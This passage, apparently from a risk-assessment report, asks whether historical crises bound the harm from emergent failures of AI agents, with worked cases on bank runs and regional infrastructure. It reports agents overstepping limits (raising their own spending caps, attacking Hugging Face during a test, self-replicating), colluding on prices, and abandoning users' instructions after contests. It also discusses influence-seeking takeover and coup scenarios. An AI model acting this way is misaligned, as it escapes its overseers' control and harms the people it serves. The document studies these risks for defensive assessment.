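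Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours. By then, the system that assigns work to Amazon's servers had such a backlog that it could not catch up, and customers had trouble starting new virtual machines for most of the day. Amazon switched off the faulty automation worldwide and limited new requests until the backlog cleared. Its other regions mostly kept running, although some of their services relied on the Virginia region.

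These cases partly support the upper-bound argument. Each failure hit many sectors at once, yet the losses were tiny compared with a depression's. But both failures were short, and unaffected systems and people could help with the recovery. A failure that lasted weeks, or disabled the tools engineers use for repairs, could be much worse. An assessor who uses these outages as evidence should also measure how long recovery took, because the original fault lasted only a fraction of that time.

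### How agents could add links

Companies that otherwise have little in common can come to depend on the same AI provider. The market shares in Kohli's study measure how concentrated the providers are, not how much their customers depend on them. Two hospitals would both count as customers even if one uses a model to draft letters and can manage without it for a day, while the other uses it to assign beds and may not be able to.

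Using two AI providers may not remove the risk that both fail at once. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude, although rival companies make them. A business using one as a backup for the other could have lost both that day.

Agents that act in several sectors could create more direct links between them. Suppose a retailer uses an agent to pay suppliers, book trucks and buy electricity for its warehouses. If a payment fails, the agent might cancel trucks and reduce its power order within seconds, where a person might have waited an hour to see whether the payment went through. Thousands of similar agents could then turn a payment problem into a sudden drop in electricity demand.

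That example is conjecture, as are most published accounts of agents that spread failures between sectors. In one scenario, Darius and colleagues imagine AI agents in a smart power grid that trade electricity, copy one another's behaviour and make prices unstable. The scenario shows how a market failure might reach the power supply, but they don't estimate how often that would happen or how much power would be lost.

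There is better evidence that agents can create links nobody has mapped. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face and the containers that Wu and colleagues tested both had connections that nobody intended. Neither case involved payments, deliveries or energy, but both are good reasons not to assume that a company's diagram of its systems shows every link.

### Correcting the bound

An assessor can start by listing what each sector needs to operate, how long it can manage without each item, and what its fallback depends on. The fallback's dependencies are easy to overlook. For example, a hospital may plan to telephone its suppliers if its AI purchasing agents fail, but that won't work if the telephone company relies on the same AI provider to run its network.

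Time limits matter because a small delay in one sector can cause a long one in another. Suppose a telephone network has eight hours of battery power, and repair crews work at a third of their normal speed without telephones. If a blackout takes six hours to repair, the telephones never fail. If faulty agents add four hours of work, the batteries run out with two hours of work left. That work then takes six hours, so power returns after 14 hours instead of six.

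Fallbacks can also disappear. Arnscheidt and colleagues point out that societies often lose the equipment and knowledge behind older methods once a more complex system replaces them. A sector that managed without computers in 1990 may be unable to do so now, so its past losses are a poor guide to how much harm a long outage would do today.

A stress test of the largest AI provider should cover every sector that uses its model and every sector whose fallbacks depend on it, and should count losses until all of them have recovered. If nobody has mapped those dependencies, the assessor should not count any fallback that a company has tested only on its own. A joint drill, in which a hospital, its suppliers and its telephone company all cut their access to the same provider on the same day, would show whether their fallbacks still work when everyone needs them at once.

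## Testing whether losses could exceed every precedent

People eventually resumed the work that past depressions, crashes and blackouts had stopped. If a joint drill showed that people could no longer run essential services without AI agents, those crises would be much less useful for bounding the harm. An emergent failure could also exceed every precedent if agents copied themselves, controlled factories or weapons, or began to pursue a shared goal.

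### When people cannot resume the work

Suppose agents produce 60% of a country's output and all stop at once. If people can restore 5 percentage points a month, recovery takes a year and the total loss is 30% of a year's output, close to the median loss from banking crises in rich countries. If the skills and equipment are gone and people can restore only 1 point a month, recovery takes five years and the total loss is 150% of a year's output. Deaths could rise more abruptly, because a city with ten days of food can get through a nine-day interruption but not a 20-day one.

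Paul Christiano's correlated automation failure is the best-known account of such a collapse. He argues that developers build AI systems by trying huge numbers of possible behaviours and keeping those that score well. A system that seeks influence would also score well, since doing its job is a good way to gain influence. Favouring systems that seem safe may not remove the influence-seeking ones, because seeming safe then becomes the best way to gain influence.

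At first, influence-seeking systems mostly make themselves useful. A few fail openly, as when an automated company runs off with its money. If people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to pay for better protection. Meanwhile, they come to rely on automation so much that they could not recover if many systems failed together. From then on, the systems have less reason to cooperate with human institutions.

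Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a few systems fail when they face conditions unlike those in their training. Their failures create unfamiliar conditions for other systems, and frightened people make further mistakes. Unlike an ordinary accident, this one leaves behind powerful influence-seeking systems that people probably cannot remove.

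Dependence on agents could cause an unprecedented loss even if no system sought influence, so it matters to a bound in either case. The story is vague about how much dependence is too much. One commenter became less confident in the scenario after rereading it, and asked whether AI systems would need to control armies or basic infrastructure before a failure became irreversible. Christiano thought it more likely that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

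### A coup by every leader at once

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that influential systems would let such a collapse happen. The most influential would also have the most to lose, so he expected them to police one another. He compared the danger to every world leader launching a coup on the same day. Humanity might not recover from that, but simultaneous coups are very unlikely unless the leaders have a strong way to coordinate.

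Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that a catastrophe might be a faster or surer way to gain influence than working within the rules, especially if the systems expected humans to take their influence back. He also doubted that strong coordination was necessary. Many military commanders seized power for themselves without it during China's warlord era in the early twentieth century. Dai thought today's leaders refrain from coups mainly because seizing power would not get them anything they want.

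Ngo answered that it depends on how powerful the systems are. He thought coordinating a catastrophe against opposition would be difficult for systems about as powerful as companies, but fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

An example shows how both could be right. Suppose a system has 100 units of influence today. If it rebels alone, it ends up with none, and if most others rebel too, it ends up with 150. If loyal systems always keep their 100, rebelling gives a system more influence on average only when the chance that most others will rebel is above 67%. But loyal systems would probably also lose influence if most others rebelled. If they kept only 50 in that case, the threshold would fall to 50%. A shock that makes each system expect the others to rebel could therefore lead them all to rebel without any agreement between them.

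Copies of one model may pass that threshold easily, because each copy's decision is good evidence of what the rest will do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do badly if everyone does it. The agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at once, which lowered their rewards. Only game points were at stake, but Ngo had considered this pattern unlikely.

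The warlord era shows that many powerful people can break away without a joint plan, but it is weaker evidence about the size of the harm, because China survived and later reunified.

### Harm with no single culprit

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* presents stories of failure in which no system needs to rebel. A robust agent-agnostic process tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it hardly matters who is in front.

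In the main story, companies adopt software that manages staff and money better than people do, and companies without it fall behind. Automated firms in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. Consumers get cheap goods, so harm is hard to prove in court. By the time people agree that the companies threaten them, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies eventually use up the farmland, drinking water or oxygen that people need.

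Critch also describes versions of the story in which engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or in which banks keep up with the companies. The ending stays the same because competition rewards companies that produce faster. Repairing or shutting down one company's agents would not change that.

Christiano and others objected that these agents are simply misaligned, meaning they do not do what their owners want. They argued that an aligned chief-executive AI would tell its board about the danger, and if food ran short, it would work as hard to secure food as it had to build factories. Christiano also thought that looking after people costs too little to make a company uncompetitive. He estimated that if most owners reinvested 99% of their income and one reinvested 95%, that owner's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional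 to reinvestment, the share falls by only about a third.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that a board might tell its AI to stop checking in because rivals' AIs had stopped, even though every board would prefer them all to slow down. Christiano answered that it is a standard case of misalignment when an AI keeps its board happy day to day while drifting from what the board really wants. Another commenter added that a few governments control most of the world's economic and military power, and could force companies to stop if their AI advisers were honest about the danger.

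Christiano's side argues more convincingly that well-aligned agents would avoid this outcome. But that objection doesn't show that the upper bound holds, because the bound has to cover agents as companies actually build them. If misaligned agents destroy farmland in pursuit of production and none of them intends the resulting famine, the famine is still an emergent failure.

### Agents that copy themselves

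A cascade often stops because it runs out of units that can fail. Agents that make new copies of themselves would remove that limit. Their number would grow if they started copies faster than people took them down, which is the test given in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026). If each copy starts another every ten hours on average and lasts eight hours, it leaves 0.8 successors and the agents eventually die out. If it lasts 12 hours, it leaves 1.2 and their number grows.

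In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks. In May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported a laboratory demonstration in which a model completed the whole process.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence for self-copying as "speculative" because the two studies they reviewed had conflicting results. Their review covered systems only up to mid-2025, so the rating is already out of date. The rating also measures the quality of the evidence, not the probability that agents can copy themselves.

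An agent's success at copying itself in a laboratory doesn't show that the copies would survive on real networks, where defenders can cut off the hardware each copy needs. Agents without permission to rent computers should make no new copies, and an assessor can test whether they do.

### Factories and weapons

In another of Critch's stories, automated companies build factories that build more factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and then produces five more a day, so the number grows sixfold daily and passes 10 million after nine days. No existing factory multiplies nearly this fast. Real ones need ore, parts and power from many suppliers, and even Critch's shut down when they run out of resources.

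A failure involving weapons would not require such an advance. Critch imagines two countries that each let a detection system retaliate automatically and with full force if it perceives an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a second version, people decide to retaliate based on false information from the faulty system.

One critic doubted that leaders would fully hand over such decisions to systems too incompetent to foresee the disaster. The reply was that leaders might trust a system with weapons because it does well at other work, and that a war could move too fast for them to take back control.

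Whether an AI agent could start a nuclear war depends on facts that an assessor with access could check, such as whether any agent can launch a weapon and how long officials have to verify its warnings. If an agent could start one, the losses from past famines and banking crises would not limit the possible harm.

### From accident to shared goal

Agents that adopt a common goal could keep a failure going by working around each attempt to stop it. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that groups of agents will tend to be more ambitious than their members. Agents with large goals need more help, so they are more likely to recruit others. Ambitious goals may then spread within the group because agents that hold them want more influence. When operators shut down some groups, the most persistent groups are likely to survive.

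The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gives mixed support to this view. According to METR, some agents risked their own chances of passing the test by running experiments to get information for the group. But Anderson points out that the group kept its modest aim of passing the test. The attack also faded once its main coordinators stopped running. A group that could restart its own members would not have that weakness, so this route becomes more dangerous if agents can also copy themselves.

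### What still limits the harm in late 2026

The case against unprecedented loss relies mainly on competing goals, staggered deployment, time to regulate, remote populations and physical limits. Otto Barten used most of these to argue that extinction was very unlikely.

Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting instructions to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. With every model it tested, the copies began to sabotage one another. But 98% of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, one of its newest models, ended in a truce. In several of those runs, the agents held a contest and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. In a separate pricing game, agents each supposed to maximise their own profit had agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

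Agents with different goals therefore won't necessarily stay divided, although copies of one model may agree more easily than models from rival companies. The truces were partly reassuring, since agents often removed their harmful code and asked a human to intervene.

Agents could get better at coordinating. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, Epoch AI expects developers to use more agents in parallel as tasks get longer, which requires the agents to share information and avoid interfering with one another. But in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) suggest that stronger models may have less to gain from teamwork. When Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a computer game, the results were poor. Agents running two of the newer models avoided conflicts mainly by not editing one another's files.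 Current agents can fix prices or join an attack together, but they are still bad at running a large shared project.

Robin Hanson's argument that agency failures are modest also depends on how easily agents can coordinate. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he notes that a child king is not obviously worse off with cleverer ministers, but he also lists easy coordination among agents as one of the things that make agency problems worse. The reply *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* points out that his argument assumes institutions or rivals can stop agents from abusing their position. Rivals that collude with those agents would not stop them.

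The assumption of staggered deployment is still weak for agents that share a model. In one of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents that started together chose the same name for their branch of a software project. In another, agents competing for a computer's time sent 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

**Time to regulate.** People can still learn from failures before larger ones happen. METR published its investigation about six weeks after the July attack. But Anderson notes that developers' safety reports contain very few tests of groups of agents. Regulators are also trying to keep up with agents that are improving quickly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the length of task that agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. If a government took two years to pass a law, that length would grow almost elevenfold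 in the meantime at the same pace.

People who live without modern technology make extinction less likely, but their survival wouldn't keep losses within the historical range. If only 80 million people in remote places survived, 99% of humanity would be dead. Remoteness would also give little protection if the oxygen ran out.

Physical limits are still the most reliable bound on losses. Agents run in data centres that people power and repair, so a failure that wrecked the economy would soon stop many of the agents too. Stopping them would not undo the damage, and this limit would weaken if robots took over the repairs.

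### When coordinated harm still counts

Most of the worst cases involve agents that coordinate. A defender of the upper bound can reply that coordinated harm is not emergent, so the bound does not apply to it.

Writers already disagree about how to classify the July 2026 attack. *Safety's second way* treats it as a failure of many agents and criticizes safety researchers for discussing it mainly as a warning of takeover by a single model. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Platformer. Anderson accepts two descriptions: the group made each agent behave worse, or the group was itself an agent.

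The theories don't draw a clear line either. Christiano sees no clear line between a system that pursues a flawed target and one that has stopped pursuing the target at all. Critch thinks a single war can be both an accident and the result of a harmful process.

Whether a failure is emergent depends on whether any participant intended the harm. Suppose agents jointly drain a payment system to finish their tasks, and the lack of payments stops food deliveries. The resulting hunger is emergent even though the agents meant to take the money. If they stopped the deliveries to force people to obey them, the harm would be deliberate and count as part of a takeover.

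A defender of the bound can reasonably exclude coordinated harm if they state the exclusion in advance and an observer can apply it without knowing how large the loss was. For example, a bound might cover only agents that cannot communicate with one another or start copies. If testing shows that some of these agents can communicate, the bound no longer applies to them. This claim is narrower than the original, but evidence can still prove it wrong.

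Excluding cases where agents coordinated makes the bound true by definition if its defender decides after a disaster whether they coordinated, or treats the size of the loss as proof that they did. No event could then count against the bound, so a regulator could not use it to estimate how much harm to expect.

A bound on harm that excludes failures once the agents coordinate can miss most of the risk, even if the exclusion is stated in advance. Suppose agents have 1,000 serious emergent failures in a decade. In ten of these, the agents start to pursue a joint goal, and each of the ten has a 5% chance of doing more harm than any past crisis. The chance of at least one such disaster is about 40%, and the bound would leave all of it out. A regulator therefore needs a separate estimate of how often emergent failures lead to coordinated action and how much harm follows.

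## Two worked assessments

Bank deposits are a favourable case for an upper bound, because agents cannot move more money than the accounts hold. No such limit exists for agents that run payments, deliveries and electricity together, so the procedure stops at an early step.

### Agents that move deposits: the claim and the record

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave a speech titled *Some Potential Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* on November 16, 2026. He warned that agents could spot better interest rates or signs of trouble at a bank and move customers' money at once, causing "runs that unfold in minutes" (quoted in Townhall's *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*, 2026). He meant both legitimate and rogue agents, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). A run by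 legitimate agents would be an emergent failure, since each would only be protecting its own customer.

A limit on the yearly probability of a bank failure is easier to defend than a claim that deposit-moving agents will never do more harm than the run on Silicon Valley Bank did in March 2023. Such a limit could be: "In any year up to 2030, the chance that deposit-moving agents unintentionally bring down an American bank with over $100 billion in deposits is below 1 in 100." The 1 in 100 is illustrative. People can agree on whether a bank failed, but they also need to know whether agents caused the run. Barr said major banks had found agents at work in retail accounts and could not verify that the customers had consented. So the claim is testable only if banks can tell agents from customers and log which of them ordered each transfer.

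The obvious comparison is the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) gives the amounts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 8 | The bank's parent company announces a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise $2 billion |
| March 9 | Customers ask to withdraw about $42 billion, almost 25% of the bank's $166 billion in deposits |
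| March 10 | Further requests reach $100 billion, and California's regulator closes the bank |

More than 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, mostly because American deposit insurance normally stops at $250,000 per depositor at each bank. A household with $20,000 in an account has much less reason to run. The 2023 run is therefore a close comparison for agents that manage companies' cash, but a pessimistic one for agents that serve households.

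Large runs are also too common to support the proposed limit of 1 in 100. American banks of this size failed after runs in at least two of the 19 years from 2008 to 2026, or about one year in ten. Starting the count in a crisis year inflates that rate. But even if the true rate were, for illustration, 3% a year, agents would break the limit by raising the rate by a third, which would add a full percentage point. The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) predicted tools that would move deposits automatically and said that runs might become much more frequent. The limit fails at this step unless its defender can show that agents would add very little to the existing rate.

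Lost output is the right measure of the wider damage, because runs can cut lending to companies that had nothing to do with the bank. The cost to the deposit insurance fund should be reported beside it. That cost was about $16.1 billion, revised down from a first estimate of $20 billion. Withdrawals aren't losses in themselves, because customers who got their money out still had it.

The recorded size of the run also needs correcting, because regulators cut it short. Requests over the two days total $142 billion, or about 86% of deposits. The exact total is uncertain because the second day's $100 billion is what managers expected, according to the Federal Reserve's review. An assessor should still record the run as "at least 25%" and test what happens at 86%.

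### Which ceilings hold

Consider an illustrative bank with $100 billion in deposits, $15 billion in cash and $10 billion in capital, the cushion that absorbs losses. One million of its customers let agents move their money, with an average of $30,000 each. It has three possible ceilings:

- **Deposits held.** Agents can move at most $30 billion directly, and customers as a whole can withdraw at most $100 billion.
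- **Insurance.** This limits what customers can lose, but not what they or their agents can withdraw. An agent told to find the best interest rate may move insured money anyway.
- **Payment limits.** A cap of $5,000 a day per customer (illustrative) would hold agents' withdrawals to $5 billion a day, so the bank's cash would last three days.

A payment limit works only if the agent cannot change it. Townhall reports that nine out of ten AI models raised their own spending limits on cryptocurrency wallets from the company Circle without human permission. The bank therefore has to enforce the limit itself and apply it to every transfer, because an agent that logs in with a customer's password may look like the customer. Barr wants strict authentication, explicit consent for specific actions and technical limits on what agents can do. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving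 money, experts warn* describes a similar idea, a controlled "choke point" until regulators set rules.

A system-wide stop would be more powerful. In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, suggested in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that work on simulated markets could explore whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to halt trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. A halt to bank transfers would be harder to justify. Investors can usually wait an hour to sell shares, but a long halt to payments would hold up wages and rent. The direct ceiling of $30 billion holds as long as balances and permissions stay the same, but an assessor shouldn't count on a market-wide stop that is still only a proposal.

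People's slowness is a weaker limit. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make agents unlikely to empty banks any time soon. Breeden also noted in June that consumers mostly used agents for recommendations and completed the transactions themselves. But agents remove that inertia as people let them complete transactions. PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack* similarly notes that a person may pause or call the bank, while an automated tool may act immediately.

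Silicon Valley Bank is also a warning against relying on depositor inertia. Its managers and supervisors seem to have assumed that customers would stay because they were loyal, according to the Federal Reserve OIG. Banks could try to calm customers during a run, and *Bank Run, Interrupted* tests bank messages on simulated depositors who have seen a viral panic post. But a message comes too late if the customer's AI agent has already moved the money. Inertia probably lowers the risk today, but it is a poor basis for a bound that runs to 2030.

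### Speed, similarity and the losses that escape

The illustrative bank's cash would last five hours if customers withdrew $30 billion over a ten-hour day, but only ten minutes if agents withdrew the same amount in 20 minutes. The faster run has the same $30 billion ceiling but leaves a central bank almost no time to arrange a loan. A past run that ended with an orderly rescue is therefore weak evidence about runs by agents unless the rescue would also have worked within ten minutes.

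How similar the agents are affects how much of the $30 billion moves at once. Breeden warned that agents may respond alike to the same triggers. Barr made a similar point about traders who use a few models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). He added that few traders yet used generative AI to trade autonomously. Suppose 80% of the bank's agents run on one provider's model, roughly the largest provider's share of chatbot use in Kohli's study. A false alarm in that model could move $24 billion. At a 40% share, it would move $12 billion, which the bank could pay in cash.

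Once the cash is gone, the bank has to sell other assets. At an illustrative discount of 15%, the losses would be:

| Who withdraws (all figures illustrative) | Withdrawals | Loss on asset sales |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on the largest provider's model | $24 billion | $1.6 billion |
| All agents | $30 billion | $2.6 billion |
| All agents, then most other customers | $86 billion | $12.5 billion |

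If the bank can sell fast enough, its $10 billion in capital covers the first two losses. The bank fails in the last row. The additional $56 billion comes from accounts that no agent controls, so the ceiling on agents does not cover any of it. This is the main way harm exceeds the bound.

Other banks can suffer too. First Republic disclosed in April 2023 that depositors had withdrawn more than $100 billion, according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve report blames Silicon Valley Bank execs — and itself*. Washington Examiner's *'Unflinching' Fed panel report reveals causes of Silicon Valley Bank's downfall* notes that federal authorities took rare steps to contain the damage, but other midsize banks still fell.

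Agents could also harm banks more slowly, without a panic. In *"AI代理时代"的银行危机*, a short item from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo describes agents that move household cash from accounts paying 0.1% to accounts paying 3–5%. At 4%, a household with $10,000 would earn about $400 a year instead of $10. Banks would lose much of the cheap funding they lend out, and a cap on sudden withdrawals would not prevent this.

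The damage is contained because money that leaves one bank usually arrives at another. The banking system as a whole still has the money, and a central bank can lend to the bank that lost it. This helps less if agents judge many banks unsafe at once or move money out of banks altogether.

The last step is to look for routes to unprecedented loss. These agents cannot destroy farmland or fire weapons, but they could cause a simultaneous run on many banks that is larger than any on record, and the procedure does not rule this out. The assessment therefore supports a $30 billion ceiling on what agents can withdraw directly from this bank, but no ceiling on lost output. The median output loss from past banking crises in rich countries, 32% of a year's GDP, can serve as a severe planning scenario, though half of those crises were worse.

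### Agents that run payments, deliveries and electricity

Suppose AI agents pay suppliers, dispatch trucks and balance the power supply for a region of 5 million people. Someone claims that in any year, the chance of an unintended failure that causes more than 1,000 excess deaths is at most 1 in 10,000. These numbers are illustrative. The claim specifies a population, a period and a measure, so it passes the first step, though nobody could confirm it just by waiting to see how often such failures happen.

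The assessor can find only partial analogies for this assessment. The Italian blackout of 2003 and the CrowdStrike and Amazon outages come closest, but in each case working systems elsewhere helped people recover within hours or days. Famines show how people die when they can't buy food, but no software was making the decisions. There are too few of these cases to estimate a rate or a tail index.

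Deaths are the right measure, but they are also the hardest to extrapolate, because they could climb suddenly once hospital generators run out of fuel. The usual figures for the recent outages count computers, cancelled flights, dollars and hours, which an assessor cannot convert into a death toll. The record is also too short to correct for missing events, because no one can estimate from a handful of public cases how many failures companies kept private.

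The next question is whether people could stop the failure or work around it. Suppose all the agents fail together once in ten years, and more than 1,000 people die only if manual payments, paper dispatch and hand control of the grid all fail as well. Each fallback fails on one attempt in ten. These numbers are also illustrative.

| How the fallbacks fail | Chance that all three fail | Yearly chance of more than 1,000 deaths |
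|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Together, because all need the same telephone network | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

The claim barely holds in the first row and is wrong by a factor of 100 in the second. The rows differ only by a link that may not appear on any diagram. Without a joint drill, the assessor cannot know which row applies, so the procedure cannot continue.

Evidence from banking suggests that such fallbacks are often missing. Breeden asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, launched in 2022. She also asked whether key firms need completely separate backup systems, or the ability to rebuild their core systems from bare machines. A central bank is still asking these questions about the firms it regulates, so it would be rash to assume that trucking companies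 have solved them.

Correcting for speed and similarity clearly raises the estimate, but nobody knows by how much. Breeden describes a dilemma that makes simultaneous failures more likely. AI is uncovering many software flaws, which companies in finance, energy and telecoms need to patch quickly, because attackers can study a released patch to find the flaw it fixes. But companies that patch quickly have less time to test, and a faulty patch can cause an outage, as CrowdStrike's update did. She wants authorities to assume a higher likelihood that many firms will be disrupted at once.

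The assessor cannot get a number for this region from the model of interdependent networks without a map of the links between its sectors. Losses could also be unprecedented if residents can no longer run essential services by hand. The assessor therefore has no upper bound on deaths and should refuse to sign off on one.

### What history still offers

Past failures can still give a regulator a starting probability. Suppose, for illustration, that outages costing at least $5 billion happen once every two years. With the published tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, outages costing at least $500 billion would happen about once every 32 to 50 years. With an index of 2, they would happen once every 20,000 years. These estimates vary enormously and cover only financial losses, but the regulator can then revise them using evidence from drills and small failures.

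History also provides a list of mechanisms to test, which is probably more useful than the probability.

| Past event | What happened | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Bengal, 1943 | Food prices rose far more than wages, although supply fell only slightly | Do buying agents react to a forecast shortage by buying early? |
| Italy, 2003 | Communications failed hours after the power did and made the restoration harder to coordinate | Can repair crews work without telephones or AI services? |
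| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Trouble at one bank alarmed customers of others | Do agents treat bad news about one company as news about all similar ones? |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | The company withdrew the update in 78 minutes, but recovery took days | How many systems would need a person on site? |
| Amazon, 2025 | Two programs each did their job and together erased an address record | Which agents can change or delete the same record? |

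An assessor can run these tests without knowing how bad the worst case is. Each test can also reveal a missing fallback or an unknown link, which is the information the second assessment lacked.

### A checklist for judging someone else's bound

It helps to ask for earlier versions of the calculation as well as the final one. The Federal Reserve found that Silicon Valley Bank had failed its own tests of whether it could raise enough cash in a crisis. The bank had also changed some of its risk-management assumptions in ways that made its risks look smaller.

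| Step | Commonest error | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| State the bound | Treating the worst past crisis as the worst possible one | The claim has no probability, period or defined agent population |
| Choose past crises | Picking the class that gives the desired answer | There is only one class, or the reason for excluding a case also applies to one that stays in |
| Choose the measure | Counting money when people could die | There is no separate figure for deaths |
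| Correct the record | Treating a crisis that somebody stopped as one that ended naturally | The data give "25%" where they should give "at least 25%" |
| Check what stops a cascade | Assuming that an old limit still works | Nobody can name who enforces the limit, or the agents can change it |
| Check human adjustment | Assuming that people will notice and take over | There has been no recent drill without warning |
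| Adjust for speed | Using a response time from a plan | The estimate assumes that staff are awake and have the authority to act |
| Adjust for similarity | Treating every agent as a separate trial | The risk of a mass failure appears to vanish as the number of agents grows |
| Adjust for links | Assessing each sector alone | The count of losses stops when engineers fix the original fault, or two fallbacks need the same supplier |
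| Look for unprecedented losses | Excluding coordinated harm after it happens | Whether a failure counts depends on how large it was |
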